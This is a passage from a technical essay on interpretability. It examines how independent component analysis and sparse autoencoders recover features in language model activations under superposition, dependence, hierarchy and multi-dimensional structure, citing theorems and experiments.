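The readout can still show when the feature is active at an explained variance of 25%, because that figure averages over all inputs and the feature is inactive on nearly all of them. Suppose the feature takes the values $+v$, $-v$ and 0, as in the earlier formula $\kappa = 1/p - 3$. An excess kurtosis of 100 then means that it is active on one input in 103, with $v = \sqrt{103} \approx 10.1$. The interference has a standard deviation of only 1.73, so a histogram of the readout has a wide central hump and two small groups near $\pm 10$.

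If we treat the interference as Gaussian, the error rates follow from the normal distribution. Out of 100,000 inputs, the feature is active on about 971:

| Threshold on the size of the readout | Active cases missed | False alarms | Detections that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.07 (halfway) | 2 | 336 | 74% |
| 6 | 8 | 53 | 95% |
| 7 | 34 | 5 | 99% |

The halfway threshold misses 0.17% of active cases and gives a false alarm on 0.34% of inactive ones. Inactive cases are about a hundred times as common, so a quarter of its detections are wrong and a higher threshold works better. The real tails are slightly heavier than Gaussian, so the highest threshold would give perhaps nine false alarms rather than the five a Gaussian would give.

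If the researcher estimates the feature as $\pm 10.1$ when the readout exceeds 7 in magnitude and as zero otherwise, the estimate explains about 96% of the feature's variance. Without this nonlinear step, the same direction explains only a quarter. The estimate would be worse for a feature with graded strengths, because its weak activations would fall below the threshold.

In this example, about 39 features are active at once. If the feature directions are evenly spread and the number of features $n$ is much larger than the dimension $d$, the gap between active and inactive cases is approximately $\sqrt{d/k}$ standard deviations of the interference, where $k$ is the number of active features. So detection depends mostly on how many features are active together and only weakly on how many exist.

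### Finding more than d directions

This no longer holds under deflation, because each new component must be perpendicular to all earlier ones. After $p$ components, a typical remaining feature direction has a fraction $1 - p/d$ of its squared length in the space left to search. Along the best available direction, the feature's contribution to excess kurtosis falls from 6.25 to 1.6 after 500 components and to 0.06 after 900, which is below the excess kurtosis of a random direction. Symmetric estimation has the same problem from the start. If we take 1,000 of the true directions at random and make them all perpendicular to each other at once, each turns by about 29° on average, and its feature's contribution drops to 3.6.

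Separate searches can find more than $d$ features, because each search climbs to a peak on the sphere and the number of peaks can exceed $d$. If all 4,000 features are equally likely to be found, about 1,150 independent runs would find 1,000 different ones, and about 35,000 would find them all. Building a full dictionary this way takes a lot of computation, but someone who wants a single feature may need only a few runs.

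The question is whether the peaks are where they should be. For the kurtosis update, substituting the overcomplete model into $E[z\,y^3] - 3w$ gives

$$w^+ = \sum_i \kappa_i\,(w^\top b_i)^3\,b_i$$

Each feature pulls $w$ toward itself with a strength that depends on the cube of its overlap with $w$. When the $b_i$ are perpendicular, this is the coordinate-by-coordinate cubing of the earlier two-source example. Otherwise, a pull toward one feature also changes $w$'s overlap with others. If all features have the same kurtosis, the formula is tensor power iteration, a method theorists study for decomposing fourth-order arrays of numbers, so their results apply to one-unit ICA with unlimited data.

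Ge and Ma (2017), in *On the Optimization Landscape of Tensor Decompositions*, analysed the function $f(w) = \sum_i (w^\top a_i)^4$ on the unit sphere, where the $a_i$ are $n$ feature vectors drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution in $d$ dimensions. When $d is sufficiently large and $n$ is between $d^{1+\varepsilon}$ and $d^{2-\varepsilon}$, the region where $f$ is at least slightly above its average contains, with high probability, exactly $2n$ local maxima, one near each feature direction and one near its negative. So $f$ can have a peak near every feature direction even when features far outnumber dimensions, with no false peaks in that region.

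The theorem requires random feature directions and covers only searches that start where the objective is slightly above its average value. A random start has an average value, but Ge and Ma conjectured that a constant number of gradient steps would be enough to raise it to the level the theorem requires. The 1,000-by-4,000 example also has too few features for the theorem, which in its stronger form requires at least some constant times $d\log^2 d$, though having fewer features should make the problem easier.

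The starting $w$ matters because every feature contributes to the update, even those that overlap with $w$ only weakly. With 4,000 feature directions, the one closest to a random $w$ typically has an overlap of 0.12, which rises to 0.21 after one update by a rough calculation. With 100,000 directions in the same space, the closest overlap starts at 0.14 but rises only to 0.15. The small contributions of all the other features add up to a large term along the old $w$, so the update barely changes its direction.

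Wu and Zhou (2022), in *Lower Bounds for the Convergence of Tensor Power Iteration*, proved that this gets worse with size. For random directions with $n$ between $d^{3/2}$ and $d^2$, the number of updates needed to find any feature from a random start grows at least as fast as a power of $d$. Earlier work had suggested that a logarithmic number would be enough. However, the delay they proved is of order $n^{2/3}/d$, up to a logarithmic factor, which is only one or two updates for 100,000 features in 1,000 dimensions. In their numerical experiments, the iteration found features from random starts over a broad range of sizes. They also proved that $f$ rises at every step for any fixed number of steps. This is encouraging for one-unit ICA, but there is still no proof that it succeeds from a random start in this range.

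Ge and Ma mention another way to find more features after the first, by removing each found component from the tensor and repeating the search. In the update above, this means subtracting the term $\kappa_i(w^\top b_i)^3b_i$ for each feature already found. This leaves the other features' directions intact, so the procedure can find more than $d$ features. It requires a good estimate of each found feature's kurtosis and whitened length, and errors still accumulate.

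### Neighbouring features can merge

Random directions in 1,000 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, but the directions of related features in a real network may not be. The French and legal-language directions in the earlier examples had an overlap of 0.6. When they were the only two features, whitening made them perpendicular. If they are instead among the 4,000 features, and the other directions are arranged so that the covariance is still a multiple of the identity, whitening only rescales the space and the two directions stay 53° apart.

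If $w$ lies between them at an angle $\theta$ from French, their contribution to the kurtosis is proportional to $\cos^4\theta + \cos^4(53° - \theta)$, which has a single peak at the halfway point. A kurtosis search in this region therefore returns an average of French and legal language, 27° from each. The result has an excess kurtosis of about 8.0, higher than the 6.3 of an isolated feature, so the mixture can't be detected from its kurtosis. For two features with equal kurtosis, the peaks merge whenever the directions are less than 60° apart (an overlap above 0.5).

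Even if we knew the exact French direction, a detector using the halfway threshold would flag an English legal text as French about 73% of the time.

### Geometries in toy models

Trained networks may not represent features in random directions, though this is a convenient assumption. Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to store five features in two dimensions. When each feature was inactive on 80% of inputs, the network stored four of them as two antipodal pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When each was inactive on 90% of inputs, it stored all five as a regular pentagon. In larger toy models, features also formed triangles and tetrahedra, often in separate orthogonal subspaces.

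"Toy Models of Superposition" describes arrangements of features by each feature's dimensionality, the fraction of a dimension it occupies. This is 1/2 in an antipodal pair, 2/3 in a triangle, 3/4 in a tetrahedron and 2/5 in a pentagon. In these shapes, $n$ features are spread evenly in $d$ dimensions and each has dimensionality $d/n$, so dimensionality is also the share of a feature's variance that a linear readout can explain.

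When two features point in opposite directions (an antipodal pair), ICA can only read out their difference, $s_1 - s_2$, and no rotation separates them. But if both features are nonnegative and rarely active together, positive scores indicate one and negative scores the other. Shi and colleagues calculate how much this helps when each feature is either 0 or 1 and is active with probability $p$. A linear readout explains half of each feature's variance, however rare the feature is. Using only the positive part of the score for one feature and only the negative part for the other explains a fraction $1 - p/(1-p)$, which is 99% for features active on 1% of inputs. This is a good reason to look separately at examples from each end of a component's scores when interpreting it.

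The pentagon is worse for a kurtosis search. If all five features have the same kurtosis $\kappa$, the sum of the fourth powers of the overlaps is 15/8 in every direction in the plane. The excess kurtosis is therefore $0.3\kappa$ whether $w$ lies along a feature or between two of them, so a search stops wherever it enters the plane. The triangle also has the same excess kurtosis in every direction, $0.5\kappa$. For the tetrahedron, kurtosis varies with direction and peaks along the features. Contrast functions that depend on higher moments can in principle distinguish directions in the pentagon and triangle, but the differences may be small.

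So the same method can work well with thousands of features at random angles and fail with three in a plane. We don't know which geometry is more common in language models. Elhage and colleagues treat their catalogue of shapes as tentative.

### What the data determine

Kurtosis captures only part of the information in the data. Identifiability theory is about whether the full distribution of the activations determines the feature directions, regardless of the method used to find them.

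If the features are independent and none is Gaussian, the distribution determines $A$, up to the order and scale of its columns, if and only if no two columns lie on the same line. This theorem, which Wang and Seigal state and attribute to Eriksson and Koivunen's 2004 work, holds for any $n$. Antipodal pairs violate the condition because their two columns lie on the same line. The pentagon and the triangle satisfy it, so the data contain enough information to find their directions even though kurtosis does not reveal them.

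As in ordinary ICA, two or more Gaussian features make $A$ ambiguous. Wang and Seigal settled the remaining case of exactly one. In two dimensions, non-Gaussian features along $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ and a Gaussian one along $(1, 1)$ can produce the same data as a model with the Gaussian feature along $(1, 2)$, because changes in the distributions of the other two features can make up the difference. In higher dimensions, for almost every choice of directions, $A$ is identifiable if $n \le d(d-1)/2$ and not identifiable if $n$ exceeds this bound by more than one. For $d = 1{,}000$, the bound is 499,500 features.

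An older result used in the proof is more helpful for isolating a single non-Gaussian feature. The data determine the directions of all the non-Gaussian features, however many Gaussian ones there are, provided that no two columns of $A$ are collinear. Gaussian noise therefore doesn't by itself make a sparse feature's direction ambiguous.

All of these theorems assume exact independence and a perfectly known distribution, which would take unlimited data to learn. They also cover only the directions of features, not their values. Wang and Seigal point out that when $n > d$, it may be possible to recover the mixing matrix but not the sources. If the features are also assumed to be sparse, their values may be recoverable too.

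### Overcomplete versions of ICA

Several methods drop the limit of $d$ components, and each pays for it differently.

Lewicki and Sejnowski's method from 2000 models each data point as $As$ plus Gaussian noise, with a prior that favours sparse $s$. For a given $A$, it searches for the most probable feature values behind each data point, then adjusts $A$ to make the data more likely. This allows any number of directions, but a matrix multiplication no longer gives the feature values. Each input requires its own optimisation, and the result depends on the chosen prior. The method also only approximates the likelihood. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, list this work among the foundations of sparse autoencoders, which replace the separate optimisation with a trained encoder.

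Reconstruction ICA, which Le and colleagues introduced in 2011, keeps the linear readout but replaces the rule that components be perpendicular with two penalties. One penalizes the error of rebuilding $x$ as $W^\top Wx$, where the rows of $W$ are the directions, and the other favours sparse scores. In the 1,000-by-4,000 example, setting the rows of $W$ to the true feature directions scaled by one half gives $W^\top W = I$, so the reconstruction is perfect. But infinitely many other sets of 4,000 directions also reconstruct perfectly, and only the sparsity penalty distinguishes among them. The method lacks the classical guarantee of finding the right directions. Its scores also contain as much interference as those of any other linear readout, which is three quarters of their variance in this example.

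*Overcomplete Independent Component Analysis via SDP* (Podosinnikova et al., 2019) recovers the matrix $a_ia_i^\top$ instead of the vector $a_i$. Symmetric $d \times d$ matrices form a space of $d(d+1)/2$ dimensions, so many more than $d$ of them can be linearly independent. Three directions in a plane, for example, are always linearly dependent, but the corresponding $2 \times 2$ matrices needn't be. The algorithm requires this independence, which limits it to $d(d+1)/2$ features. For $d$ = 2,304, the limit is about 2.7 million features, but the unknown matrix also has that many free entries, whereas one-unit ICA updates a vector of 2,304 numbers.

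Wang and Seigal's algorithm decomposes the array of fourth-order cumulants, which for $d = 1{,}000$ has a trillion entries (about 42 billion without symmetric duplicates). They applied it to synthetic data, small image patches and protein measurements. One-unit ICA uses the same fourth-order information without constructing the array, because each update needs only an average over the activations.

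### How many dimensions a decoder needs

Suppose that all the directions are known and that at most $k$ of the $n$ features are active on any input. The number of dimensions needed to read the features back depends on the decoder and on what counts as success. Shi and colleagues and Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, give these results, here in this section's notation and for a fixed error tolerance:

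| Decoder | What it guarantees | Sufficient dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| One linear map | Small error for every possible combination of $k$ features | order of $k^2\log n$ |
| One linear map, random directions | Small error with high probability for any given combination | order of $k\log n$ |
| Sparse optimisation | Exact recovery of every combination, for suitable directions | order of $k\log(n/k)$ |

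The first bound, which Garg and colleagues proved in 2026, is nearly the best possible when $k$ is small relative to $n$. They also showed that any linear map needs on the order of $(k^2/\log k)\log(n/k)$ dimensions, even when the designer can choose both the feature directions and the reading directions.

The difference between $k^2$ and $k$ comes from how interference adds up. Overlaps between random directions are of size $1/\sqrt{d}$. In the worst case, all $k$ active features shift a readout in the same direction, for a total of about $k/\sqrt{d}$, and keeping this small requires $d$ to grow with $k^2$. Usually the shifts have mixed signs and mostly cancel, leaving about $\sqrt{k/d}$, so $d$ only needs to grow with $k$. In the 1,000-by-4,000 example, 39 overlaps of 0.027 would add up to slightly more than the feature itself if they all had the same sign, but to about a sixth of it with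 random signs.

Vompa's proof assumes that the directions are random and that the feature values don't depend on them. The bound is conservative, so he also compared a Gaussian approximation with simulations of up to 4,096 features in up to 512 dimensions, with 40,000 trials per setting. The approximation matched the observed failure rates closely when failures were rare. The error rates in the threshold table above come from the same kind of approximation.

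These guarantees cover all $n$ readouts at once, which is harder than reading one. The halfway threshold has a false-alarm rate of 0.34%, which is tolerable for a single feature. Across all 4,000 features, that rate gives about 13 false alarms per activation, alongside the 39 active features. Raising the threshold to 7 gives about 0.2 false alarms and 1.3 misses. The $\log n$ in Vompa's bound reflects the extra margin needed to keep thousands of readouts correct at the same time.

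Sparse optimisation gets its guarantee differently. Basis pursuit, for example, looks for the feature values with the smallest total absolute size that satisfy $As = x$. This lets it attribute part of a readout to the neighbouring features that caused it. Klindt and colleagues likewise use sparse coding to get features out of superposition. However, the calculation requires every column of $A$, and a one-unit search estimates only one. Someone with one direction can centre, scale and threshold its scores, but subtracting the interference requires finding the other features, or at least the ones that overlap with it most.

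## When features are dependent, grouped or nonlinear

ICA can fail even without superposition, because it also assumes that features are independent and that each varies along a single line. Properties of text often break both assumptions. Legal texts and contracts are dependent features because every contract is a legal text, and so are recipes and drinks because recipes often mention drinks. The day of the week doesn't vary along a single line because its seven values form a cycle.

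### A parent feature and a child feature

Suppose a parent feature A, "legal text", is on for 10% of inputs, and its child feature B, "contract", is on for half of those inputs and no others. Both have the value 1 when on and 0 when off, and their directions are $a$ and $b$. The activation is then zero on 90% of inputs, $a$ on 5% and $a + b$ on 5%.

The values of A and B have a correlation of 0.69. A full ICA fit returns uncorrelated components, so it can't return this pair. But the same activations have another description:

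$$x = s_A\,a + s_B\,b = (s_A - s_B)\,a + s_B\,(a + b)$$

Here $s_A - s_B$ is the feature "legal text but not a contract". This feature and "contract" are each on for 5% of inputs and never on together, so their correlation is only $-0.05$.

"Contract" and "legal but not a contract" are also less Gaussian than their parent, A. An on/off feature with probability $p$ has excess kurtosis $1/(p(1-p)) - 6$, which is 15.1 for each of these two features at 5% and 5.1 for A at 10%. As the readout turns from "legal but not a contract" to "contract", its kurtosis falls to a minimum at A and then rises again. A search that maximizes kurtosis therefore moves away from A and, from a random start, is equally likely to end at either of the other two. Log-cosh ranks the three features in the same order.

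The writing directions follow from the second description. The "legal but not a contract" component has writing direction $a$, and the contract component has $a + b$. Haufe's formula, applied to the contract component alone, gives almost the same direction, $0.95a + b$. The formula takes the difference between average activations with and without contracts, so the coefficient of $a$ is 0.95 because A is on for all contracts and for 5% of other inputs.

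The contract component detects contracts perfectly, but adding its writing direction, $a + b$, to an activation also raises the "legal text" value. If $a$ and $b$ are perpendicular and equally long, this direction is 45° away from $b$. The other component fails as a detector of "legal text" because it misses every contract. Adding the two scores would recover A, but a one-unit search returns only one of them. How much the other component misses depends on the child's share of the parent. If contracts made up only 5% of legal texts, it would miss only that 5%.

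Geometry might help undo the error. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) builds on evidence that parent and child features tend to have perpendicular directions, while features at the same level may overlap. The paper's sparse autoencoder finds the dictionary direction that best matches an activation, subtracts its contribution, and repeats this on what remains. On synthetic hierarchies, it preserved the structure within and between levels better than existing SAEs did. In the contract example, subtracting the part of $a + b$ that lies along $a$ leaves $b$. However, two sibling features with overlapping directions would look the same as this parent and child, so the correction requires knowing that one feature is the parent of the other.

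### Absorption and hedging in sparse autoencoders

SAEs can make the same error. Each entry in an SAE's dictionary, called a latent, has a reading direction in the encoder and a writing direction in the decoder. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) gives the example of a latent that seems to detect "cities in the USA" but stays off for New York and Detroit, where a latent for the specific city turns on instead. In this pattern, called feature absorption, the encoder of the general (parent) latent switches off when the specific (child) latent is active, and the child's decoder contains the directions of both features.

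ICA produces this same pattern in the contract example, but for a different reason. SAE training penalises active latents, so the penalty is lower when one latent represents a contract than when two do. ICA has no such penalty, but it selects for rare, nearly uncorrelated scores, which leads to the same pair.

Chanin and colleagues' main subject is a different error, feature hedging, which occurs when an SAE has too few latents for all the features. They studied it in SAEs with a single latent, trained on two perpendicular features in 50 dimensions. One feature was on for 25% of inputs, and they varied how the other depended on it:

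- When the features were independent, the latent learned the more common one correctly.
- When the second was a child, on for 20% of the parent's inputs, the latent mixed in about a quarter as much of the child as of the parent, in both encoder and decoder. A stronger sparsity penalty didn't help.
- When the features were positively correlated but each could occur alone, the latent mixed them under a weak penalty and separated them under a strong one.
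- When they were negatively correlated, the latent mixed in a negative amount of the second feature, whatever the penalty.

The cause is the reconstruction error, which is smaller when a single latent rebuilds two related features imperfectly than when it rebuilds one perfectly. If the latent reads and writes along the same direction and we ignore its nonlinearity, the direction of greatest variance minimizes this error. For the parent and child in their experiment, this predicts a ratio of 0.25, which matches their result. In the contract example, it predicts a latent about 32° from the parent's direction.

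For perpendicular $a$ and $b$ of length 1, the methods then give these results:

| Method | Reading direction | Writing direction |
|---|---|---|
| One-unit ICA, if it ends at "contract" | $b$ | $0.95a + b$ |
| One-unit ICA, if it ends at "legal but not a contract" | $a - b$ | $0.95a - 0.05b$ |
| SAE with two latents (absorption) | $a - b$ and $b$ | $a$ and $a + b$ |
| SAE with one latent (hedging) | $0.85a + 0.53b$ | $0.85a + 0.53b$ |

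One-unit ICA avoids hedging in this example because its objective doesn't include reconstructing the activation. Its scores are exact on/off signals, although one of them corresponds to an unwanted category. The single-latent SAE learns an imprecise version of the parent feature that responds more strongly to contracts than to other legal texts.

Hedging also appears in SAEs trained on language models. Chanin and colleagues trained SAEs with 128 to 65,536 latents on Gemma 2 2B, added 64 latents to each, and continued training. They measured how far the old decoder directions moved along the new ones, compared with random directions. This movement was much larger at widths of 4,096 and below, and it did not reach zero in any SAE. When they added a single latent to an SAE with 8,192, the new latent learned to respond to stylesheet links in web pages. The old latent whose decoder direction lost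 the most along the new one responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used in these links.

Making the SAE wider reduces hedging but worsens absorption. Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested dictionaries of increasing size, resist absorption, but their small inner dictionaries cause hedging. Chanin and colleagues gave the inner dictionaries less weight in training, so the two errors partly cancelled. This improved several benchmark scores, but they don't expect it to remove either error completely.

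### When features overlap only partly

Most related features are not strictly parent and child, so it helps to know how much dependence a search can tolerate. Let $y$ be the clean score of one feature and $t$ any score uncorrelated with it, both with mean zero and variance one. Turning the readout from $y$ toward $t$ by a small angle $\varepsilon$ changes its excess kurtosis to approximately

$$\kappa(y) - 2\varepsilon^2\left[\kappa(y) - 3\left(E[y^2t^2] - 1\right)\right]$$

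Assuming that $E[y^3t] = 0$, which always holds for on/off features, the feature remains at a peak if $E[y^2t^2] - 1$ is less than $\kappa(y)/3$ for every such $t$. Under independence, $E[y^2t^2] = 1$, so any feature with positive excess kurtosis meets this condition. "Legal text" in the contract example does not meet it. The left side is 8, because everything else in the activation varies only when the text is legal, and the right side is 1.7.

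Milder dependence does not harm a one-unit search. Suppose two features are each on for 5% of inputs and share 30% of their active inputs, which gives them a correlation of 0.26. The left side is then 3.6 and the right side 5.0, so each feature still has a peak at exactly the right reading direction. This holds until they share about 44% of their active inputs. A full ICA fit cannot return both directions correctly, because it requires them to be 90° apart after whitening and they are only about 75° apart. Symmetric estimation would turn each direction by nearly 8°.

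The one-unit search does converge more slowly here. Near the peak, each update only reduces the error to about 0.7 of its previous size.

### Measured dependence among components

Oyama, Yamagiwa and Shimodaira (2024), in *Understanding Higher-Order Correlations Among Semantic Components in Embeddings*, measured this kind of dependence in word embeddings, which assign one fixed vector to each word. They fitted all 300 components at once to 300-dimensional embeddings of about 254,000 words. For each pair of components, scaled to variance one, they calculated $E[S_i^2S_j^2]$, the average product of the squared scores. This average is 1 for independent components and higher if large scores tend to occur together.

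| Words with the highest scores on each component | $E[S_i^2S_j^2]$ |
|---|---|
| "dna", "proteins" and "acid", "hydrogen" | 2.32 |
| "blood", "organs" and "disorder", "mental" | 2.12 |
| "greek", "athens" and "goddess", "gods" | 2.00 |
| "dishes", "sauce" and "beer", "ale" | 1.93 |
| "dishes", "sauce" and "statesman", "astronomer" | 0.99 |

Words that belong to both topics produce the high values. "Ribose" and "deoxyribose" score highly on both the DNA and acid components, and "Demeter" and "Hephaestus" on both the Greek and goddess components.

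Oyama and colleagues also asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, which of two components was more closely related to a third. One was the component most dependent on the third, and the other came from the 30% least dependent on it. The model chose the more dependent component 69% of the time and the other 27% of the time. When the fifth most dependent component replaced the most dependent one, these shares moved closer together, to 56.5% and 40.5%. The remaining dependence between components therefore partly reflects their meaning.

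A value of 2.3 would not by itself move a sparse feature's peak. By the condition above, it matters only if the feature's excess kurtosis is below about 3.9. A feature whose positive and negative values are equally common has excess kurtosis that low only if it is active on more than 14% of inputs. But Oyama and colleagues measured ICA's components, which may be less dependent than the features. In the contract example, the same average is 8.6 for A and B but 0.10 for the two components that ICA selects. Oyama and colleagues also tested only one kind of word embedding, so their figures may not apply to activations inside a language model.

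### Features that need several dimensions

Some features can't be represented along a single line. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) calls a multi-dimensional feature irreducible if no rotation and shift splits it into statistically independent parts or into parts that never occur together. Latitude and longitude could be reducible, because a network might represent them as two independent numbers.

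One way to find irreducible features is to group SAE dictionary directions by cosine similarity, rebuild activations from one group at a time, and examine the result. In GPT-2, this method showed that the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each formed a circle in calendar order. Days and months also formed circles in Mistral 7B. Intervention experiments on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B indicated that these models use the circles to answer questions such as which day comes two days after Monday.

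As with the pentagon of features, a kurtosis search can find the plane of such a circle but not a meaningful direction within it. If the feature is active on a fraction $p$ of inputs and all positions on the circle are equally likely, the excess kurtosis is $1.5/p - 3$ in every direction, which is 27 when $p = 0.05$. The same is true for seven equally common days of the week spaced evenly around the circle, so one search may stop at a direction that contrasts Monday with Thursday and Friday, and another may stop at a different contrast.

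Independent subspace analysis looks for independent groups of components instead of independent single components, and allows any dependence within a group. *Separation Theorem for Independent Subspace Analysis with Sufficient Conditions* illustrates this with a party where groups of people discuss unrelated topics. People in the same conversation respond to one another, so only the conversations are independent. The method returns a subspace for each group, and the axes within each subspace are arbitrary.

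One way to find a grouped feature is to run ordinary ICA and then merge the components that remain strongly dependent. Two perpendicular scores on the weekday circle are uncorrelated, but their $E[S_i^2S_j^2]$ is $1/(2p)$, or 10 for a feature active on 5% of inputs, which is far above the values that Oyama and colleagues report for related topics. Another way is to search for two perpendicular vectors that make the combined score $y_1^2 + y_2^2$ as sparse as possible. This is useful for finding only the weekday feature, because it fits two vectors instead of a full set of components.

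Researchers have yet to show that subspace methods work at the scale of language models. *Real and Complex Independent Subspace Analysis by Generalized Variance* reports examples with up to a few hundred dimensions. The number of dimensions in each group may also be unknown. *Independent Process Analysis without A Priori Dimensional Information* handles this case for time-series sources under certain conditions.

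Finding the right plane also doesn't establish what positions in it mean. Engels and colleagues found that phrases for earlier or later times of day shift the weekday representation toward the neighbouring day, which suggests a continuous circle. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) disputes this. When they moved the activation around the circle in equal steps at an early layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the model's output changed little near each day and quickly between days. Stating a clock time shifted the representation by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44–60° apart, and phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused similar shifts. Moving the activation along the circle hardly changed the model's predicted hour, but moving it in a direction outside the plane changed the prediction by one or two hours. Weekday activations from ordinary web text also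 clustered near the seven days.

I find this fairly convincing evidence that the weekday feature has seven states, at least in the models they tested. The plane is still the right thing to isolate, because seven directions in two dimensions can't all be read out linearly without interference. But after finding the plane, a researcher should assign each activation to the nearest day instead of interpreting the activation's exact angle.

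### Structure that the network may not use

In the contract example, the two descriptions of the data produce identical activations. No method that uses only those activations can determine whether the network itself works with "legal text" and "contract" or with "legal but not a contract" and "contract", because the answer depends on what later layers read from them.

*Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, develops this objection. It distinguishes features of the activations, which explain the activations' statistics, from features of the model, which the model uses in its computations. For example, if all of a network's inputs lie on a complicated curve, its activations may show the curve even if the network treats the input coordinates as unrelated.

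Another of its examples has objects that are either red or blue and either square or circular. Later layers use colour and shape separately, but an SAE with four latents learns "red square", "red circle", "blue square" and "blue circle", because each object then activates one latent instead of two.

The components ICA finds depend on how often objects appear in the inputs. Let colour and shape each be $+1$ or $-1$, independently and equally often, with perpendicular directions of equal length. If every input contains an object, ICA correctly finds colour and shape. If only 10% of inputs contain one, and both values are zero otherwise, the excess kurtosis is 7 along the colour and shape directions but 17 along the directions halfway between them. The search then returns a component that contrasts red squares with blue circles, or one that contrasts red circles with blue squares. This is the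 same failure as in Hyvärinen and Oja's textbook example of two uncorrelated but dependent variables.

The essay also describes a small network that approximates $x^2$ using ten hidden neurons. The output weights define the only direction in the ten-dimensional hidden space that affects the output, and decomposing the hidden activations is unlikely to reveal that direction.

Gradients can supply the missing information. The gradient of the output with respect to the activation shows how much each small change to the activation would affect the output. In the $x^2$ network, every gradient is a multiple of the output weights, so PCA on the gradients finds the right direction. If a later layer reads "legal text" from the activation, its gradients likewise point along the reading direction for A, which a kurtosis search on the activations would avoid.

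This is harder in a large network. When the output depends on many features, each gradient is a weighted sum of their reading directions, so we have to unmix the gradients too. People who had tried related methods described them in the essay's discussion as brittle and painful to train. The essay also suggests using activations from several layers or decomposing the weights directly, but expresses doubt that any published method in its basic form handles all of its examples.

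Several commenters replied that imperfect directions are still useful. Someone who finds "red square" and "red circle" has learned that the network represents redness, and can combine their effects on later layers to get the effect of "red". The essay's defenders answered that the same argument would justify using raw neurons, which represent the activations perfectly and which a researcher could also combine after studying later layers. They said the purpose of a decomposition is to find the right combinations, but agreed that their argument doesn't prove the approach must fail.

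I think the reply is right for detection. A monitor for contracts needs only a score that is high for contracts and low for everything else, and the ICA component provides one even if the network organises the information differently. The objection is stronger when the goal is to change the network's behaviour, because adding $b$ and adding $a + b$ may affect later layers differently.

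## Choosing a sparse variant

Researchers use the name "sparse ICA" for two methods. One favours components whose values are zero on most inputs, so a French component in a language model would score near zero on most texts. The other favours components whose weight vectors have few nonzero entries, so the French component would involve only a few neurons.

*A New Basis for Sparse Principal Component Analysis* (2020) uses "sparse ICA" to mean ICA with sparse values and shows how these relate to sparse weights. In a data table with one row per observation and one column per variable, sparse PCA looks for sparsity across the columns and sparse ICA looks for it down the rows. Running sparse PCA on the transposed table therefore amounts to running sparse ICA on the original.

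Sparse values are the better assumption for most network activations, because features need not align with neurons. In Gemma 2 2B's 2,304-dimensional activation space, a unit vector in a random direction has typical entries of about 0.02, and their absolute sizes add up to about 38. For a vector that picks out a single neuron, the sum is 1. A method that penalises this sum therefore favours individual neurons, even if the French direction involves all of them. Assuming sparse values avoids this bias, because rotating the activation space changes a feature's weights but not its values. Sparse weights are more plausible just after a nonlinearity that acts on each neuron separately, such as ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero.

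### From a heavy-tailed density to an L1 penalty

Suppose that an activation is $As$ plus Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2$ in each coordinate, and that each feature value has the density $p(s_i) = Ce^{-\alpha|s_i|}$. This is the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and heavier tails than a Gaussian. By Bayes' rule, the most probable feature values for an activation $x$ maximise

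$$e^{-\lVert x - As\rVert^2/2\sigma^2}\; e^{-\alpha\sum_i |s_i|}$$

Taking the logarithm, reversing the sign and multiplying by $2\sigma^2$ turns this into minimising

$$\lVert x - As\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i |s_i|, \qquad \lambda = 2\sigma^2\alpha$$

The second term is an L1 penalty, which penalizes the sum of absolute values. *Independent component analysis for brain fMRI does not select for independence* (Daubechies, Roussos and colleagues, 2009) offers this derivation as a possible reason why common ICA algorithms are good at finding sparse components. A Gaussian density would instead give a penalty on squares, which shrinks all values but rarely makes any exactly zero.

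The same expression is the objective of sparse coding. Ordinary ICA is the special case with no noise and as many features as dimensions. Reconstruction is then exact, so only the penalty matters. For a single component on whitened data, the task becomes

$$\text{minimise } E\,|w^\top z| \quad\text{subject to } \lVert w\rVert = 1$$

Log-cosh is a smooth version of this objective, because $\log\cosh y$ is almost exactly $|y| - 0.69$ once $|y|$ exceeds about 2. Running FastICA with log-cosh is therefore already close to using an L1 method.

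| Method | Quantity to minimise, averaged over activations | How it computes the values |
|---|---|---|
| ICA with Laplace features | $\sum_i \lvert w_i^\top z\rvert$, with perpendicular unit vectors $w_i$ | One inner product each |
| Sparse coding | $\lVert x - As\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i \lvert s_i\rvert$ | A separate optimisation for each activation |
| SAE | $\lVert x - Df\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i$ | A trained encoder, $f = \mathrm{ReLU}(Ex + b)$ |

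The table shows an early form of the SAE loss. Newer variants such as TopK SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ largest values. Sparse coding and SAEs rely on the reconstruction error to keep the values from shrinking to zero, whereas ICA fixes the length of $w$, so it can search for one feature without accounting for the rest of the activation.

The methods also treat small values differently. If the columns of $A$ are perpendicular unit vectors, sparse coding moves every readout toward zero by $\lambda/2$ and sets those smaller than $\lambda/2$ in magnitude to zero. ICA keeps small readouts unchanged, and they may contain real information. Daubechies and colleagues used ICA on brain scans to identify which of eight kinds of image a person was looking at. Even after they excluded the areas that responded most strongly to the categories under comparison, FastICA's maps of the remaining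 areas gave the right answer 73% of the time. The usual practice of keeping only very strong responses would have discarded more than 60% of the measurements in these areas, and accuracy was much lower without them.

### Independence or sparsity?

Daubechies and colleagues argue that sparsity, rather than independence, explains ICA's success on brain scans. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) records activity in many small volumes called voxels, and ICA separates the recordings into maps. Each voxel is a data point, like one input to a network. They tested FastICA and InfoMax, the two most common algorithms in the field. InfoMax trains a small neural network to separate the components, and the version they tested assumed that the components were heavy-tailed.

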